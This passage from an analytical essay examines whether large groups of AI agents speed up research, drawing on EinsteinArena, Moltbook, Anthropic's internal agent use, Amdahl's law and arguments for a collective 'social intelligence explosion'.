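The record rose by 11 in a couple of months, as much as it had risen in the previous 45 years. This is a jump in a very narrow result, and the path to it shows agents building on one another's work. But agents under the researchers' direction added ten of the 11 spheres, and the open network added only one. Nobody ran the same agents separately for comparison. Users of the site don't have to say who operates an agent, so people may have helped in ways that left no trace.

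Moltbook's agents often ran on some of the best models then available, so a lack of ability can't explain why they achieved so little. EinsteinArena and DeepMind's run both gave agents a shared list of problems, quick scores and a reason to read each other's work. Moltbook had none of these. The three conditions occurred together, so we can't tell from these cases which matters most. But the quality of the scoring clearly matters. EinsteinArena's organisers checked their scoring programs by hand and corrected them when agents exposed flaws, while DeepMind's agents reported a flaw and nobody acted on it in time.

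### Agents inside AI companies

The closest thing to a country of experts is the group of agents working inside an AI company. Anthropic has reported running roughly 30,000 agents at once. That is 0.06% of Amodei's 50 million, but three times as many as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Even so, the company has found no sustained doubling of its pace of development.

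These figures are compatible. By Amdahl's law, if 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Anthropic would have to eliminate half of the working time. The calculation treats a share of the work as a share of the time, and AI also speeds up work that people lead, so the actual gain could be larger. Still, one measure of automation rose more than 25-fold in six months without a comparable change in the speed of research.

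All these numbers come from Anthropic, which chose what to measure and used its own models to rate the work. Outside evidence covers the models rather than the company's research. On 20 November, METR published an update based on its tests of publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Anthropic's pace may have changed since the summer, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

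The way companies organise their agents also limits what we can learn from such figures about a hive mind. According to the website of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what AI systems can do, agents work well together when one uses another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They struggle when they have to deal with one another as lasting peers, each with its own goals and no one in charge. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a success of the first kind. In August, a version of Claude directed about 60 other agents and proved that more than 66% of the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on Riemann's line. The previous best was about 42%. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November superseded the August result, but that result still shows what one coordinator with a few dozen helpers could already do.

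Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran an experiment that suggests why more agents might not bring proportionally faster progress. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a research topic and access to papers and software, and told them to keep making useful progress, but gave them no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers estimate that they would need months to review it all. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, though they don't claim that everything is correct or new.

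Ten times as many agents would mainly have lengthened that queue. The pair also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Counts of activity are therefore a poor guide to results. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) reports that GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, recorded 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. That increase does not show that software became five times more useful.

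### The argument for a social intelligence explosion

If poor organisation limits agents more than lack of ability does, the next large advance might come from organising them better. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that people are wrong to expect a single mind that improves itself until it far exceeds everyone else. They regard human intelligence as already collective, and they say earlier intelligence explosions created new social units of thought and did not depend on better individual brains. Language let people accumulate knowledge without each having to rediscover it, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored that knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts helped to run an economy he did not understand.

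Their second piece of evidence is the behavior of single models. In earlier research by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote out something like a debate, using different viewpoints to question and correct their own reasoning. Developers had trained the models only to reach correct answers, not to debate. Encouraging this style improved accuracy on hard problems. Evans and colleagues expect future agents to create copies of themselves to work on parts of a problem and then recombine the results, in mixed societies of people and AI that grow "like a city".

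The historical pattern is suggestive, but it is an analogy and gives no rate or date. The research on reasoning models could also support the opposite conclusion, since a model that can hold a useful debate with itself needs other agents less. Sunehag adds that a collective may outperform its members and still need more total work than a single system with the same combined resources, because some of the work goes into organising. Sunehag thinks one agent that keeps the project's records and directs the others under human control can avoid some of this extra work.

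Evans and colleagues make a stronger case that agents will need institutions, such as defined roles and ways to settle disputes. They cite Moltbook as an early glimpse of agent society, and the two studies of it show that a million agents achieve little without such institutions. DeepMind's objectors correctly identified the problem and lacked only the authority to act.

Better institutions could also cause a jump. New rules for a shared workspace can reach every agent without retraining, like the software that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. If a company had a million capable but mostly uncoordinated agents, a better way to assign problems and check answers could multiply their results very quickly.
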